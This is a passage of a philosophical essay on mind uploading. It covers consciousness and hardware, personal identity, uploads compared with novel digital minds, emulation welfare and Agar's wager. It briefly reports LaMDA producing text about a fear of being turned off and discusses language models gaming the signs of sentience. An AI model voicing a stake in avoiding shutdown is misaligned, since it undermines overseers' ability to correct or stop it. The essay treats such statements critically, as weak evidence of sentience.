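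| A program that imitates the person without simulating neurons | No guarantee | Depends on the hardware, not the program | Not conscious |
| Playback of a recording | No guarantee | Depends on the hardware, not the recording | Not conscious |

Separate devices do at least as well as shared software on every view in the table. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to the view that organization is enough for experience, 20 percent to IIT and 30 percent to the view that experience requires living tissue. A conventional computer would give her a 50 percent chance of keeping her experience. Separate devices would raise that to as much as 70 percent if they satisfied IIT. If experience requires living tissue, no artificial hardware would preserve it.

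*Neuromorphic* chips, which imitate the brain's parallel circuits, are the closest thing to such hardware today. Tononi and Koch see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the brain couldn't one day approach our level of consciousness. Marshall and colleagues have proposed testing the idea by modeling a neuromorphic computer that simulates a simple system, as the 117-unit computer did. They think the neuromorphic computer might turn out to have little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system's, or one that matches it.

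The calculation will be hard because the number of ways to divide units into two groups grows so quickly, from seven for four units to about 8 × 10³⁴ for 117. The researchers could take shortcuts with the conventional computer because it has bottlenecks, but neuromorphic hardware has few. An exact score would be impossible to calculate for a brain-sized machine, so a buyer would have to judge the machine by its design.

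On some "neuromorphic" chips, a single circuit serves many simulated neurons in turn, so the label doesn't guarantee a separate circuit for each neuron. A cautious buyer would want a permanent physical device for each neuron, direct connections between the devices, and all of them working at once. If Godfrey-Smith is right about brain rhythms, the buyer would also want the devices to produce real electrical oscillations that affect one another.

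If conventional computers were the only ones available, she could still insist on a program that kept a separate record for every neuron and updated each record from those of neighbouring neurons. Software engineers routinely make programs faster by merging steps and removing whatever doesn't affect the output. After enough of these changes, an upload might lose the brain's organization without behaving any differently, and the person running it might never know.

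## Whether the person survives the conversion

Even if an upload feels exactly what the human would have felt, it may be a different person. Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin is *qualitatively* identical to him, as two new cars of the same model are to each other, but not *numerically* identical, because there are two of them. Since two people can share an organization, organizational invariance can't show that an upload with Chalmers's organization is Chalmers.

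Philosophers disagree about what connects a person with their later self. On biological views, a person lasts as long as a particular living organism or brain. On psychological views, a person lasts as long as later memories, intentions and other mental states grow out of earlier ones in the right way. On closest-continuer theories, the person is whichever later being is most closely related to the original. On further-fact views, identity is something beyond these connections, such as a soul. Chalmers leans towards a psychological view but isn't sure of it, and he sets out one argument that uploading is death and another that it is survival.

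### BioDave and DigiDave

Suppose that yesterday technicians uploaded Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings who remember being Dave: BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave, that Dave's house and friends are his, and that DigiDave is a copy. This is the basis of Chalmers's argument for pessimism:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
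2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is attractive because the computer may be doing exactly the same thing whether or not BioDave survives. A closest-continuer theorist can deny the premise and say that DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is gone. But DigiDave's identity with Dave would then depend on what happens to a different body, perhaps in another building, and Chalmers expects some people to find that unacceptable.

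An optimist could instead deny the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, questions why BioDave's opinion should take precedence, since DigiDave is equally convinced that he is the original. That is a fair reason not to let BioDave decide, although DigiDave would be just as convinced if he were wrong. The main difficulty is that BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, they are the same person, which is hard to believe when only one of them has a toothache.

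Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as *fission*. Derek Parfit imagined an operation that puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, where both keep working well. The two patients can't both be identical to the original person, because they aren't identical to each other. Yet it seems wrong to say that the original has simply died, since either half on its own would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that the original person stands in the relation that matters to both patients, without being identical to either. In the same way, Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. Weber's *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) also defends the idea that one person could become several. Chalmers points out that this raises awkward questions about ownership, such as which of them would get the house.

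Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that whether a person survives uploading depends on what kind of thing a mind is. Goldwater thinks that a mind can be uploaded only if it is like a novel, an abstract thing that can exist in many copies at once. The leading theories of personal identity, on Goldwater's reading, treat it as more like a painting, which a perfect reproduction can't replace. If minds are like novels, there is no question of whether BioDave or DigiDave is the real Dave, because both are copies of the same work. The comparison is imperfect because copies of a novel keep the same text, while BioDave and DigiDave start to differ as soon as their experiences do.

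### One percent a month

Chalmers's argument for survival starts from the same Dave, but now surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Dave₁₀₀ is the person who exists after 100 months, when the brain is entirely artificial.

1. After each month's operation, the patient is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
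3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies the first has to say that Dave dies when he loses some particular 1 percent of his brain. Chalmers can then divide that 1 percent into smaller and smaller pieces until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron is fatal. Neurons die in everyone's brain, and we don't normally think this kills anyone.

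A critic might do better to say that survival comes in degrees, or that midway through the process there is no fact about whether Dave still exists. On the first view, the operations kill him gradually. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be gradually killing us too. This is a good reply to someone who objects to new matter as such, but it is less effective against someone who thinks a person needs a living brain, because ordinary replacement swaps living tissue for living tissue.

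Chalmers strengthens the case by imagining that Dave stays conscious while surgeons replace his neurons over a few hours. He then argues in four steps:

1. Replacing one neuron or a small group doesn't interrupt consciousness, so it is continuous from each moment to the next.
2. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the process.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
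4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

The first step assumes that the fading argument succeeds. Chalmers explicitly supposes at the start that functional duplicates keep the same experiences. If Dave's experience instead faded as the chips went in, his stream of consciousness might end when four fifths of his brain was silicon. If Mogensen is right that the middle cases are vague, there would be a period in which it was indeterminate whether the stream still existed. So replacing the brain slowly doesn't reassure someone who worries that chips can't support experience.

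The psychologist Susan Blackmore would reject the third and fourth steps. In *She won't be me*, she writes that "every time I seem to be conscious this is a new ephemeral self". If that is true, Dave doesn't survive gradual uploading, but he doesn't survive ordinary life from one period of consciousness to the next either, so he has no special reason to avoid the surgery.

The fourth step is that a single stream is enough for survival, which doesn't make it necessary. People survive general anaesthesia, which interrupts the stream, so the argument leaves open whether they could survive scan-and-copy uploading. Chalmers suggests that they could. If Dave survives replacement over hours, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over minutes or seconds, and the limiting case is replacing his whole brain at once. This conclusion contradicts the one about DigiDave, so at least one of the two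 arguments must fail.

According to Chalmers, a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. Most people think the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one at a time over many years, but that a duplicate built from scratch would be a new ship. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic about instant uploading too, but he is more confident about gradual uploading, which he calls "certainly the safest method of uploading". By "safest" he means that a person is most likely to survive it as themselves, though the surgery might well be harder.

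### Whether slow replacement has any advantage

Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that a person survives both procedures or neither. They link the two through a third procedure, instant replacement, which is like nanotransfer except that the devices take over from all the neurons at once when someone flips a master switch.

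Wiley and Koene first compare instant replacement with a version of scan-and-copy that builds an artificial brain, identical down to the last atom, somewhere else. The obvious difference is distance, but even a device inside the skull sits 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. If distance mattered, survival would have to stop at some exact number of centimetres or decline gradually with distance, and they find both ideas absurd. They then compare instant replacement with slow replacement, which differ in speed. Working around the clock, surgeons would have to replace about 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, or a million a second to finish in one. Again, any rate chosen as the point where the patient starts to die seems arbitrary.

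Wiley and Koene also add up the tiny distances for all the neurons and get a total of hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which makes a few metres across an operating room look trivial. This sum doesn't show much. If 50,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre to the left, their movements add up to 25 kilometres, but the crowd as a whole has moved only half a metre.

The comparison also doesn't show which verdict is right. Wiley and Koene favour survival in both cases, but they quote Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who find it odd that a person could jump from a brain to a computer without passing through the space between. Corabi and Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual uploading, because they think it raises the same problems. Someone who agrees with them can accept everything Wiley and Koene say about distance and speed and still conclude that nobody survives either procedure.

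Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the middle position that a person could survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy. A tree that slowly replaces its cells is still the same tree, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced in an instant, most people would say the result was a new tree. So the speed of replacement seems to matter for ordinary objects.

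Weber explains this with *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A new part does not belong to the object at first, but becomes one of its parts after working with the others for a while. In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, so established parts cause 97 percent of the next state. At five parts per unit the figure is 85 percent, and at ten it is 70 percent. If all the parts are replaced at once, the figure is zero, and Weber concludes that the old object no longer exists.

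This is a good answer to the objection that speed couldn't matter, but it doesn't show that uploading would need to be very slow. The share of new parts is roughly the settling time divided by the length of the procedure. If an artificial neuron takes one second to settle in, during which it might exchange many signals with its neighbours, a five-minute procedure would keep the share at about 0.3 percent. If it takes six hours, the share would be 25 percent even in a one-day procedure. Weber doesn't say how long a neuron takes to settle in, and it isn't clear how anyone could find out.

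Weber also rejects the idea that two physically identical brains must have the same claim to be the original person. A brain's history matters too, since a perfect duplicate of you that arose by chance on another planet wouldn't be you. This seems right, but a scanned upload doesn't arise by chance, because its memories come from the original brain through the scanner. Some psychological theorists accept any causal route of this kind, so they can be optimistic about scan-and-copy too. Weber's case for treating gradual replacement and scan-and-copy differently depends on the narrower view that a person lasts only as long as one continuing piece of "mental hardware" does. He calls this view arguably the standard one, but admits that it is contested. He also accepts that as replacement gets faster, the view leads to either a sharp cut-off or a range of vague cases, and replies that we are already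 committed to one or the other for trees and cars.

According to Weber, gradual replacement might even satisfy a biological theorist who thinks that a person is a living organism and that the organism could survive with an artificial brain. But conversion also means giving up the rest of the body. On this theory, Dave could survive all 100 months of surgery and then die when the hospital disposed of his body, even if the computer that had been doing his thinking kept running.

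### What philosophers say

In 2009, the PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person and makes a duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers reports that 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies. Their answers depended heavily on what they thought personal identity consists in.

| View of personal identity | Share of philosophers | Said survival | Said death |
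|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

The 2020 PhilPapers survey included a question on whether mind uploading, described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation, is survival or death. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2 percent towards death, and 18.4 percent gave some other answer. Respondents were more pessimistic about uploading than about the teletransporter, for which the figures were 35.2 percent survival and 40.1 percent death.

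One likely reason for the gap is doubt about consciousness. A teletransporter produces a living brain, but someone who thinks an emulation would feel nothing might answer "death" for uploading. In the same survey, only 39.2 percent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious. The uploading question didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual, so the results don't show how many philosophers would agree with Weber.

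### A loss to the person and a loss in total

Suppose a woman has 40 good years ahead of her as a human, and that destructive uploading today would produce an upload with 40 equally good years. If the upload is her, she gets 40 good years either way, but if it isn't, uploading kills her today and someone else gets those years.

If only total welfare matters, 40 good years count the same whether or not the upload is the same woman. A death followed by an equally good new life is then no loss in itself, and if the upload lived well for 400 years, the conversion would be a great improvement even if the woman never experienced any of it. The total would still include the grief of relatives who believed she had died. And if the upload had no experience, her 40 years would be lost with nothing to replace them.

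Indifference about identity doesn't make destructive uploading the best choice, though. If technicians could make the same upload without harming her, there would be 80 good years in total instead of 40. Killing her would then lose 40 good years, unless the resources that kept her alive could do as much good elsewhere. Many people would also say that killing her wrongs her, however good the life that follows, but that objection doesn't count if only total welfare matters.

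Her own reasons needn't be entirely selfish, since Goldwater mentions that someone might want to create an upload who wasn't them to look after their loved ones. But most people who hope to upload want to go on living, and Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that this hope rests on two conflicting ideas. The first is that uploading is possible because a person is just a pattern of psychological or physical connections. The second is that personal identity is what matters, which Parfit argued is false if a person is just such a pattern.

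Weir illustrates Parfit's reasoning by comparing one upload with two. If identity is psychological continuity that doesn't branch, you survive when your mind is uploaded to one computer. If it is also uploaded to a second computer, neither upload is you, so you don't survive. Yet it would be absurd to welcome the first procedure and dread the second when the only difference is an additional upload. So the fact that the upload was you can't be what made the first procedure worth having. Parfit thought it was still reasonable to want someone in the future to remember your life and carry out your plans, but that this deserved less concern than people usually have for their own survival.

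Someone considering uploading could reply that if Parfit is right, ordinary survival from one year to the next consists of the same kind of connections, so uploading would be no worse than staying human. But if survival matters less than people think, death does too, and the woman would have less reason to want the extra years she would have as an upload.

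## Converted humans compared with novel digital minds

People who want digital minds to exist could convert humans into uploads or build novel digital minds that aren't copies of anyone. The replacement arguments give more reason to think that an upload would be conscious than that a novel mind would. But conversion risks an existing person's life, and building a novel mind doesn't, so a higher chance of consciousness isn't enough to make conversion the safer choice.

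### What an upload has that a new mind lacks

The fading argument starts with a human everyone accepts as conscious and makes a series of replacements that leave the person's organization unchanged. That is why Joe keeps his old judgments, and why it seems absurd to suppose that his experience has faded.

A novel digital mind is not connected to a human brain by a series of replacements that preserve function. Suppose engineers rewired a human brain, step by step, until it had the structure of a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Each step would change what the brain did. Halfway through, the person might say that bright colors looked dull, or stop making sense. If the person's experience faded, their judgments could fade with it, as they do when someone falls asleep. Chalmers's argument does not rule out this kind of fading, so it gives no reason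 to think that the resulting language model is conscious.

The argument gives no reason to think that the model is unconscious either. An octopus isn't a functional duplicate of a human, but that doesn't show that it feels nothing.

The replacement arguments also slightly strengthen the case that novel digital minds could have experiences. If living tissue isn't necessary for experience, one general objection to all digital minds fails. When Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts whether a computer system could ever have experiences, the experts' reasons for thinking so included gradual replacement. But we still need a theory of which organization matters to determine whether a novel mind has the right one.

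Theories differ on what a novel digital mind would need to be conscious, and some require little. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, describes a working group that asked whether existing AI systems have a global workspace, which broadcasts information to all of a system's specialized processes. The group was sceptical about the system it examined most closely, because that system sent its results to one chosen output instead of broadcasting them. But the group found no obvious technical barrier to building a simple workspace deliberately. Birch finds it hard to believe that such a system would have feelings, since it might have no body, no goals and very little intelligence. He admits that this reaction could be a reason to doubt the theory.

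An upload's makers don't have to know which features of the brain's organization are important for consciousness. If they copy that organization closely enough, the copy will include a workspace, feedback loops and any other feature at that level that turns out to matter. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) describes a white paper that warns of a "Human Benchmark Problem", the problem that humans may be an imperfect guide to consciousness in AI. A human is clearly the right comparison for an emulation of a human brain, though the hardware may still make a difference.

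### Learned words and copied brains

Novel minds could still provide evidence that they are conscious, for instance by telling us what they feel. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after it generated text describing a "very deep fear of being turned off". Google called his claims "wholly unfounded".

Such statements are weak evidence because of what Birch calls the *gaming problem*. A list of signs of sentience covers only a few of its effects, and a system can learn to produce those effects because people treat them as signs, without being sentient. Birch once looked for investment funds that avoided fossil fuels and found that some still had oil companies among their largest holdings, because the companies had learned to meet the funds' criteria. A language model can game the signs of sentience without intending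 to. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings and being believed, so it would produce convincing descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

Suppose, for illustration, that we think a novel mind has a 40 percent chance of being conscious. A conscious mind would describe its feelings convincingly 95 percent of the time, and an unconscious one trained on human writing would do so 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a convincing description would raise our estimate from 40 percent to only about 41 percent. If an unconscious system would give such a description just 20 percent of the time, hearing one would raise our estimate to 76 percent.

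A model's denial that it is sentient is also weak evidence, because companies have instructed their models to describe themselves as non-sentient, as Birch notes. He imagines a model that, when asked to write an advertisement for a soldering iron, replies that it is miserable and wants to be treated as a person. He would count this as slight evidence of sentience but would still suspect that something in the model's instructions had given it a reason to be persuasive.

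Birch thinks the problem doesn't arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains. If an emulated mouse protects an injured leg, it does so because of circuits copied from a mouse, and nobody trained it to look hurt. A human upload will have read novels and will know how people talk about pain, but the same is true of the human it came from. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* points out that a language model's sophisticated behaviour derives from our own. An upload's behaviour does too, but it comes from a copy of the processes that make people speak rather than from a record of what they said.

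Birch says that we should take an emulation's behaviour "at face value". That seems right for judging whether the engineers have copied the right processes. But we can't tell from behaviour, or from the reports of partial uploads, whether those processes produce experience in silicon.

Even the more modest conclusion depends on how the engineers made the emulation. If they had to guess how some neurons behaved, they might adjust their guesses until the upload talked like the original person. Its normal conversation would then be weak evidence that they had guessed correctly, and the gaming problem would return through the engineers' choices. Good evidence would have to come from behaviour they hadn't used to tune the emulation.

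Behaviour is better evidence of sentience in some novel minds than in others. Birch imagines simulated creatures about as complex as fruit flies that evolve for thousands of generations in a virtual world. They begin to tend their wounds and avoid places where they were hurt, although they have never encountered a real insect or any human writing. He would treat them as *sentience candidates*, his term for systems with a realistic enough possibility of feeling that ignoring it would be irresponsible. Evidence from behaviour therefore favours uploads strongly over language models, but much less strongly over minds that develop without human examples.

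Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test that tries to avoid the gaming problem by keeping an AI away from anything written about consciousness. Examiners then check whether the AI can grasp ideas such as an afterlife or swapping bodies, which Schneider and Turner think come easily to a conscious being. Birch objects that a language model isolated this way would have almost no chance of passing. If he is right, failing would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't conscious.

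### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked the experts how likely it was that some system of each type could in principle have experiences, and which type would produce the first digital mind. These were the median answers.

| Type of system | Some such system could have experience | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
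| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

The first column fits the view that uploads are the better bet, but it is less informative than it seems. The experts were judging whether *any* machine learning system could have experience, which is much easier to accept than the claim that a particular one does. One consideration they raised was that machine learning could in principle approximate any computation, including a brain simulation. If the question is read that way, the two types should have nearly the same score. The gap between a good upload and a typical novel mind could therefore be much wider than 18 points.

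The survey also doesn't independently support Chalmers, because some of the experts relied on arguments like his. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who regard digital minds as likely or important.

The second column matters more for anyone hoping to choose between the two routes, because the choice may not be available in time. The experts expected machine learning to come first mainly because companies are investing in it, while large brain simulation projects have fallen short of their goals. Birch has followed OpenWorm, one of the smallest brain simulation projects, which began in 2011 and aims to reproduce a roundworm's 302 neurons in software. In 2014 its model controlled a Lego robot that stopped when something touched its nose, but the project never produced a full emulation of the worm.

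*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts expert timelines for emulating a human brain in the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless artificial general intelligence speeds up the work. Those forecasts are generally for running the emulated brain for a few seconds. A society that wanted its first digital minds to be uploads would therefore have to wait decades before building novel ones. Caviola and Saad's experts were divided but slightly in favour of a ban on creating digital minds until 2040, which on these timelines would end before anyone could upload.

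### The chance of failure and the cost of failure

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that consciousness requires biology. Suppose also that if it doesn't, an upload has a 90 percent chance of being conscious and a novel digital mind has a 40 percent chance. The upload's overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, and the novel mind's is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

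| Outcome | Upload | Novel mind |
|---|---|---|
| Not conscious, because consciousness requires biology | 30% | 30% |
| Not conscious for some other reason | 7% | 42% |
| Conscious | 63% | 28% |

On these numbers, an upload is more than twice as likely to be conscious as a novel digital mind. But most of the upload's risk of not being conscious, 30 points out of 37, comes from the possibility that consciousness requires biology, and better engineering can't reduce that. Most of the novel mind's risk comes from uncertainty about its design, which a better theory of consciousness might reduce.

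If a more convincing version of the fading argument lowered the first figure from 30 percent to 10 percent, the upload's chance would rise to 81 percent and the novel mind's to 36 percent. The upload's chance would rise more because there is less doubt about its organization.

A novel mind could also be more conscious than an upload. If integrated information theory is right, an upload on a conventional computer has at most tiny fragments of experience, while a novel mind on suitably connected hardware might have rich experience. Under that theory, the comparison depends on the particular machines, not just on whether a mind is an upload or novel.

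The 63 percent figure is the probability that any given upload would be conscious, not the share of uploads that would be. If consciousness requires biology, none of 100 uploads would be conscious. If it doesn't, about 90 would be. Novel digital minds would also lack consciousness in the first case, so a society can't protect itself by converting half its people and building new minds as well, because only the people with living brains would still have experiences.

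Failure is also worse when a human is converted. Someone whose brain is destroyed to make an unconscious upload loses the rest of their life, whereas creating an unconscious novel mind wastes money and electricity, and perhaps the affection of people who believed it was conscious.

We could destructively upload the woman with 40 good years ahead of her, or we could leave her alone and use the same computers for a novel mind. Suppose either digital mind will have *L* good years if it is conscious. Uploading her gives an expected total of 0.63*L* good years, while leaving her alone and building the novel mind gives 40 + 0.28*L*. Uploading gives more only if 0.35*L* is greater than 40, so *L* must be more than about 114 years.

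So if digital lives are long enough, the higher chance of success can outweigh the total years lost. But this calculation trades her 40 years against the years of a mind that doesn't exist yet, and it includes a 37 percent chance that she dies and nobody gains anything. It also leaves out whether a conscious upload would be her.

If technicians could scan her without harming her, the expected total would be 40 + 0.63*L*, which is higher than the other two totals for any value of *L*. They could also scan the preserved brain of someone who had already died of natural causes, if preservation kept enough detail. In both cases, the upload would come from a brain known to have been conscious, and nobody would have to die to make it. The replacement arguments therefore favour emulations over novel minds, but they don't favour converting people over copying them. Someone might still choose conversion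 in the hope of living on as an upload, but that reason concerns their own survival rather than how to make a conscious digital mind.

### Emulations that suffer

An upload could also be conscious and have a terrible life. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says we should assume that an emulated animal may have the same level of consciousness as the real one, so pinching a simulated mouse's tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

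Leaving out the pain systems is humane but makes the emulation less useful as a test. Researchers would want to know whether they could copy a whole mouse brain before they tried a human one. An emulated mouse without pain would no longer have a duplicate brain, and researchers couldn't use it to check whether they had copied pain correctly. Virtual painkillers avoid part of this difficulty because researchers could compare an emulated mouse on a drug with a living mouse on the same drug.

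Sandberg thinks the first human scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. He compares scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success", because it would probably destroy the original brain. He argues that if we must not let a human in the same condition die, we must not switch off the emulation. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he foresees many emulation "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

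*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. At that price, a patient would cost between $175 million and $700 million a year. The hospital could save money by running the patient slowly or storing the file until someone found a treatment. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg asks whether emulations would have a right to live at normal speed and whether we should store the ones that go wrong.

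Each successful upload might require many failed attempts. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations while engineers choose between models as one of the technology's ethical problems. If engineers tried 1,000 settings for one person's brain and ran each for ten minutes, the runs could add up to almost seven days of confusion and pain before the final upload woke up, and it would remember none of it.

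Novel minds may suffer during development too. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts thought that intense suffering during training could outweigh other good and bad experiences. But we have more reason to worry about a damaged human emulation, because most of it would be a copy of something we know can suffer. Mistreating any upload is a more serious risk for the same reason, since its similarity to a human is evidence that it is conscious.

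Someone could copy an upload illegally, edit it, or erase it. Chomanski (2022) treats this vulnerability as a separate ethical problem and thinks other writers have given it too little attention. A human who converts takes on these dangers along with any benefits. Sandberg says backups would be one compensation, because an emulation that was destroyed and then restored would lose only the memories it had formed since the last backup. He calls this a partial death and thinks it might not be as bad as ordinary death.

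### When an upload is no longer a duplicate

Few people would become uploads just to stay exactly as they were. Chalmers expects technicians to load a scanned brain into a computer and then enhance the upload. But if they change the upload's organization, it stops being a duplicate of the person, and organizational invariance no longer guarantees that it has the person's experiences.

Some changes to an upload are fairly safe, because living brains go through them too. If an edit gives an upload an organization that a living human brain could have had, the edited upload duplicates that possible brain. We have good reason to think a person with such a brain would be conscious, so we have the same reason to think the upload is. Teaching an upload Portuguese by adjusting its connections would meet this condition if the result matched what lessons could have produced.

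The fading and dancing qualia arguments probably wouldn't apply to an upload whose memory had been replaced with a searchable database, because no living brain works that way. Whether they apply to merged uploads may depend on how the merging is done. Engineers might connect two uploads with simulated nerve fibres like those that join the two halves of a brain. Two living brains joined this way would presumably still have experiences, though it isn't clear whether there would be one mind or two. If the engineers instead averaged the strengths of all the connections in the two uploads, the result might not correspond to any working brain.

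Running an upload faster doesn't alter its organization, though speed might matter for other reasons. Pressure to cut costs is a bigger threat to that organization. At a running cost of $20,000 an hour or more, an upload's owner, or the upload itself, would have a strong reason to replace expensive circuits with cheaper code that gave the same results at work.

If 1 percent of an upload's remaining original circuits were replaced every year, about half would be left after 69 years. Unlike the chips in Joe's brain, the new code may have removed a mood or a mental image that made no difference to the upload's work, along with the processes that would have let it notice the loss. Joe would at least keep his judgments, but the upload could lose its judgments too, and a simple program could supply the cheerful reports everyone expected.

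An upload that has changed this much is a novel digital mind with a human ancestor. In the illustration, its chance of being conscious might fall from 63 percent towards 28 percent, but the person has already given up their biological body. Keeping an unedited copy would help if somebody was willing to run it and had reason to suspect that the edited one was no longer conscious.

A cautious person could allow only changes that a living brain might go through. That would preserve the evidence for consciousness but rule out many of the improvements that made uploading attractive.

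### The case for building new minds

Since a novel mind has no human original, nobody has to risk dying to create it. Designers who weren't sure whether a system would be conscious could also put off building it until the theories improved, and no existing person would be worse off. A dying person who hopes to be uploaded can't wait in the same way.

Designers could also try to make a new mind's life good. An upload inherits the human brain's capacity for chronic pain, grief and panic, and any attempt to remove them is an edit of the kind just described. A new mind wouldn't need to have them. Caviola and Saad asked experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040, and then asked whether such minds would have good lives overall. The experts disagreed but leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists cited design for well-being and the minds' ability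 to change themselves, while others feared neglect and mistreatment.

The possible benefits are very large. *Digital Minds* summarizes Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's point that digital minds could multiply quickly and greatly outnumber humans. A fast digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. By comparison, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects human emulations to run at most about five times faster than normal speed. But numbers and speed would multiply suffering just as easily. *Digital Minds* cites a warning by Saad and Adam Bradley that digital suffering could quickly swamp other kinds.

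Designers of new minds could try to make something better than an upload, but a lot depends on whether they could tell if they had succeeded. We know roughly what hurts and helps an upload because we know what hurts and helps people, and the dancing qualia argument gives some reason to think that the upload feels the same things. We would know less about a new mind, since we would have to work out which of its states felt good. A company could easily train a system to say that it was happy, and the gaming problem would make that statement almost worthless as evidence.

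As a possible compromise, engineers could study many donated brains and then design a new one that matches no particular person but is well within the normal human range. Organizational invariance covers duplicates of any conscious system, and Chalmers's reasoning doesn't seem to require that the original ever existed. So if the principle is true, and a living person with that brain would be conscious, a digital version would be conscious too. It would have most of an upload's advantage without anyone giving up a body, and the engineers could choose a naturally cheerful temperament.

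Such a mind would cost more than a language model and take much longer to develop. It would also need a childhood or invented memories, and many people would object to giving anyone a false past. It would still be unconscious if experience requires living tissue.

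## Which doubts would justify keeping biological bodies

Agar argues that uploading is a bad bet even for someone who finds the replacement arguments fairly convincing and believes that uploads are probably conscious, because she has a good life to lose and less to gain than she might suppose.

### Searle's wager

Agar calls his argument Searle's wager and models it on Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Kurzweil thinks a computer could be conscious and Searle thinks it couldn't, so a person deciding whether to upload faces four possible outcomes.

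| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact | You live, with the same enhancements |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead |

For simplicity, Agar assumes that a conscious upload would be the same person. He also applies the wager to gradual uploading, at the point where chips replace neurons as the main basis of someone's mind. He expects people to be happy to replace outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision. But if Mogensen's neural holism is right, replacing the visual neurons could make it indeterminate whether the person has any experience at all.

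In Pascal's wager, any chance of an infinite reward is enough to justify the bet. The stakes in Agar's argument are finite, so the size of the chance matters. He imagines someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think. She could defend that view vigorously in a debate, but she would still have to allow a 20 percent chance that uploading would kill her. Agar thinks a 20 percent chance of death, or even a smaller one, makes uploading irrational.

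Whether a doubt about uploading justifies keeping a biological body depends on how much a person stands to lose and gain by uploading. Agar thinks she stands to lose a great deal, because biological life extension will probably arrive before uploading does. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that new therapies will eventually add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, so that people could live for a thousand years. Agar's argument holds even if this takes a long time, because he claims only that it is easier than uploading, which would require a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert everything relevant into computation.

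He also thinks that the extra gains from uploading would matter less to us than their size suggests. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Biological enhancements would already let people live much longer, avoid disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge, and we have few desires that only a vastly more intelligent upload could satisfy. Such an upload might even stop caring about things that matter to us now, including its children's welfare.

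*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) points out that an upload wouldn't have to become vastly more intelligent. But if it stayed much the same, the benefit of uploading is less clear for someone who already had a long and healthy biological life.

### Levy's replies

Agar (2010) wrote that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that a rule against any action that might cause death forbids too much to guide anyone. According to a summary of the debate by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Levy's examples include crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar approves of, which might kill you if he is wrong about how separate the brain's parts are.

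Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). As *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* explains, he conceded that the risk has to be above some reasonable threshold, but argued that the risk of uploading exceeds it. He gave no figure and appealed instead to modesty, arguing that we should take seriously the possibility that people who disagree with us are right if they are equally well informed and have no ulterior motive.

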